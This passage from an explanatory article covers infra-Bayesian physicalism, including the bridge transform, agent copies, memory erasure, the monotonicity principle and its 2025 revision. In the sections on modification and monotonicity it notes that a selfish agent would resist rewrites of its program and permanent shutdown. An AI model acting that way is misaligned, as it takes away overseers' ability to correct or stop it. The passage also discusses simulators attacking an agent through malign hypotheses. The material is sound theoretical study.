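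This is close to requiring that a bridge end at the object that does the reasoning. It also covers Bensinger's AI, which couldn't tell which voltage in its chip stood for a 1. The voltages depend on G's output under either convention, so G runs in both cases.

The agent chooses a policy in advance. For each policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which G follows that policy wherever G really runs, and calculates the worst expected loss among them. The loss may depend on which programs run and what they output. An agent can therefore care about what happens to other people after it is destroyed, because its loss can depend on the programs that correspond to their lives. A drawback is that a simulated person or diamond counts exactly as much as a physical one.

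### Copies, anvils and altered memories

If an engineer duplicates the robot and both bodies receive the same inputs, nothing changes, because the universe was already running G on those inputs. A bridge prior would have to divide its weight between two bridges. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one server counts as two if it computes every byte twice to catch errors, or if it has thicker wires. Copies that see different things count separately, since a universe can run G on both "red room" and "green room".

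An anvil that smashes the chip ends the run of G, because nothing in the laboratory then depends on what G would output next. Debris that decodes to high rewards does not count as a continued life, because it would be the same debris whatever G's output was. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as that of its best-off copy, and treat any life that ends early as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Adding a constant to every loss therefore can't make death attractive to this agent, although it can for AIXI. The robot still needs a hypothesis that describes its chip, and must give that hypothesis enough weight before the first accident.

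Kosoy treats modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it. A rewritten program still counts as G if it provably gives the same answers, but is a different program if its answers differ. A selfish agent would resist a rewrite that changed its answers, while an agent that cares about the outside world could welcome a better successor.

Radiation that flips the robot's choices is harder for the theory. The agent treats G's output on a history as under its control only if the universe ran G on every earlier stage of that history and G chose the actions in it. This rule, which Kosoy and Appel call tentative, prevents anyone from exploiting the agent by simulating it with false memories. But if the robot's history records an action that radiation flipped, the condition fails from then on, and the agent treats its later outputs as outside its control. Hardened AIXI instead recomputes its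 choices and learns from the mismatch.

The pill that erases yesterday's memories causes less trouble. If the robot remembers Monday and Wednesday but not Tuesday, the universe ran G on Monday's history and then on every stage of the history that continues with Wednesday, so the condition holds despite the gap. Tuesday's memories belong to a branch that stopped at bedtime. The theory does not solve Yudkowsky's problem of remapping inputs for a new sensor, because it fixes the agent's possible actions and observations at the start.

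### The prior, and what simulators could still do

Kosoy wants a simplicity prior over hypotheses, but she and Appel left its exact definition open. She suggests adapting Solomonoff's construction by letting programs consult an oracle whose answers are subject to complete Knightian uncertainty. A hypothesis then has to describe the laws of the universe and how they depend on the outputs of programs, but it doesn't have to specify the robot's location or how to read its camera.

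This removes much of the simulators' advantage. In the earlier camera example, the honest hypothesis no longer needs the 200 bits for finding the camera and decoding its signal, while the simulators save only the roughly 16 bits for reading their output channel. If the other numbers stay the same, the honest hypothesis goes from 42 bits behind to about 140 bits ahead.

But the other numbers may change. The simulators' total included 400 bits for our laws because they had to divide their effort among many universes. If the number of copies doesn't matter, simulators with enough computing power could run the robot on the data of every simple universe at once, and their hypothesis might then take little more than 100 bits. Kosoy and Appel expect hypotheses with too many copies to have little influence on the agent's choices, because almost everything happens in them whatever the agent does.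 They concede that some loss functions are exceptions, and simulators who reward the same choice in every simulation might also get around this defense.

They conclude that attacks by simulators remain possible, but malign hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, so an agent might defend itself by requiring its plausible hypotheses to agree. Kosoy also conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree on whether they are in a simulation, since none of them treats its own viewpoint as special.

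Defenders of Solomonoff induction could reply that the universal prior already contains the physicalist one. Kosoy and Appel accept that, for a selfish agent, their theory amounts to a Cartesian theory with a peculiar prior. But specifying that prior requires the agent's own source code, and AIXI has no finite source code because it is incomputable. For computable agents, they cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured with the Solomonoff prior, cannot exceed its Kolmogorov complexity, so the constant in the dominance bound would grow with the agent's intelligence. Conversely, by the same argument, an intelligent physicalist would take a long time to learn that it lived in a Cartesian world.

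Kosoy later qualified this argument in the interview with Filan. An agent with access to a powerful enough computer may be able to refer to itself through a short program for that computer. Some Cartesian agents might then discover physicalism on their own, so the constant could be small.

### Why ordinary probability fails here

Kosoy argues that the theory needs Knightian uncertainty, because with ordinary probabilities the transform implies that nearly every program is always running. We can see why in the one-bit universe if the bit is always 0 and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half. Let m be the probability that the program isn't running, k₀ the probability that it runs and outputs 0, and k₁ the probability that it runs and outputs 1.

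Replacing every output by 0 deletes the k₁ cases and leaves a probability of m + k₀ on the output 0. By the test, this must not exceed one half. Replacing every output by 1 gives the same limit for m + k₁. Adding the two gives

2m + k₀ + k₁ ≤ 1.

If the three probabilities add up to one, m has to be zero, and the program certainly runs although nothing depends on it. If they add up to less than one, m can be above zero but cannot exceed the probability of the less likely output. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, the set includes, for each output, an assignment that makes it certain, so the problem doesn't arise.

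The agent also makes bad choices. To evaluate an action, it counts only the outcomes in which it takes that action, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose it assigns a 99% chance to turning left, with a loss of 0.2, and a 1% chance to turning right and falling off a cliff, with a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.198 for turning left and 0.01 for turning right, so the agent turns right. When it evaluates turning right, it treats the other 99% as an outcome with zero loss, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana".

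A Bayesian agent such as self-reflective AIXI would divide by the 1%, which restores the loss of 1 for turning right. One could try to repair the transform the same way, by comparing the bit's conditional probabilities given each output, which would yield the values of d in the table. Kosoy's argument shows that her transform needs Knightian uncertainty, but not that every Bayesian definition of "running" must fail.

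She also argues more broadly that an agent inside a universe cannot have a full description of something larger than itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* similarly claims that no agent can specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. Reflective oracles are a counterexample for idealized agents with ordinary probabilities, but the argument holds for a robot with a real chip, such as one running Soares's shrunken predictor.

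The reflective approach has theorems about prediction loss and about how agents with unlimited computing power behave together, but its hypotheses don't have to identify which physical process is the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a criterion for identifying that process, but no comparable theorems.

### An agent that can't want fewer programs to run

With the original transform, an agent can infer that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Suppose the program in the one-bit universe computes a person in agony, and the agent wants it not to run. In the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does, so this wish never affects the agent's choices. If the program computes a happy person, the worst case is that it doesn't run, and the agent has a reason to build a computer that runs it. The loss must therefore never rise when more programs run, a constraint Kosoy and Appel call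 the monotonicity principle.

It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome and that adding another world, however miserable, never makes things worse. A selfish agent would also have reason to resist permanent shutdown. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle seems to exclude ordinary human values. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death to agony give some probability to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the principle. In practice, they expect it to mislead an AI mainly when the only alternative to destruction is something even worse.

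Matolcsi's *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the trouble to worst-case reasoning. In his example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this torture but none of the child with the ice cream. If extra copies of the same experience add little, the agent counts the new torture as making the world only slightly worse, and it accepts the trade.

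Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows that anything could be running somewhere. She and Appel had assumed this because it makes the transform behave well when a hypothesis becomes more detailed, which she suspects is important for learning. The example still seems a serious objection to the 2021 version, which makes this assumption.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a revision that removes the principle, with mathematics by Kosoy. The new "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits. When the bit is always 0, the transform implies that the program isn't running, so an agent can prefer that result. Selfish agents also no longer have to judge their lives by their best-off copy.

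Unlike the old transform, the revised one can add possibilities when a hypothesis becomes more precise. Ogren's counterexample has one physical state and a program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running. If it then learns the output, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out. The old transform left both possibilities open.

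### Which encodings matter

The definition ignores how a program works, which leads to some odd results. If someone accurately predicts what the robot would do in a red room and writes it down, the note depends on G's output, so the universe counts as running the robot in a red room. A selfish agent could then incur a loss for a scenario that exists only in a prediction. Kosoy and Appel consider this an artifact and expect that less selfish loss functions can avoid it.

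Some choices of encoding provably make no difference. For example, adding a program that inverts the output of another doesn't change the conclusions about which of the original programs the universe runs. But a simplicity prior needs a language for writing down hypotheses, so the choice of universal machine matters here, as it does for Solomonoff induction. With infinitely many programs, the transform also needs information about how the space of outputs divides into individual programs.

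The result can even depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis fixes a program's output in advance, the transform counts that output as a fact recorded in the physical universe, whether or not any computer has run the program. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the hypothesis, its memory is such a record. This answer works for hypotheses the agent has learned, but less well for those it is only considering.

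### The missing loss bounds

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no counterpart to Solomonoff's convergence theorem. As a consistency check, Kosoy and Appel did prove that translating an ordinary hypothesis, with a fixed boundary between agent and environment, into their theory leaves every policy's expected loss unchanged, provided that nothing in the environment simulates the agent. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy says that simple bounds should be provable too. If a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. But there is no obvious harmless experiment that would show a robot what an anvil would do to its chip.

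With monotonicity resolved, Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, and notes that guarantees will require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. Kosoy has drafted a definition of learning for these agents. It requires them to learn the results of computations rather than the laws of physics, because an agent can't always learn the laws by experiment when some mistakes are irreversible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for worst-case reasoning in reinforcement learning, but does not provide the missing bound for the bridge transform.

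Even with the conservative transform, Kosoy expects a limit on what such theorems can guarantee. An agent can learn that a program is running but cannot learn with confidence that a program is not running, which is what a robot would need to know about its own program after the anvil falls.
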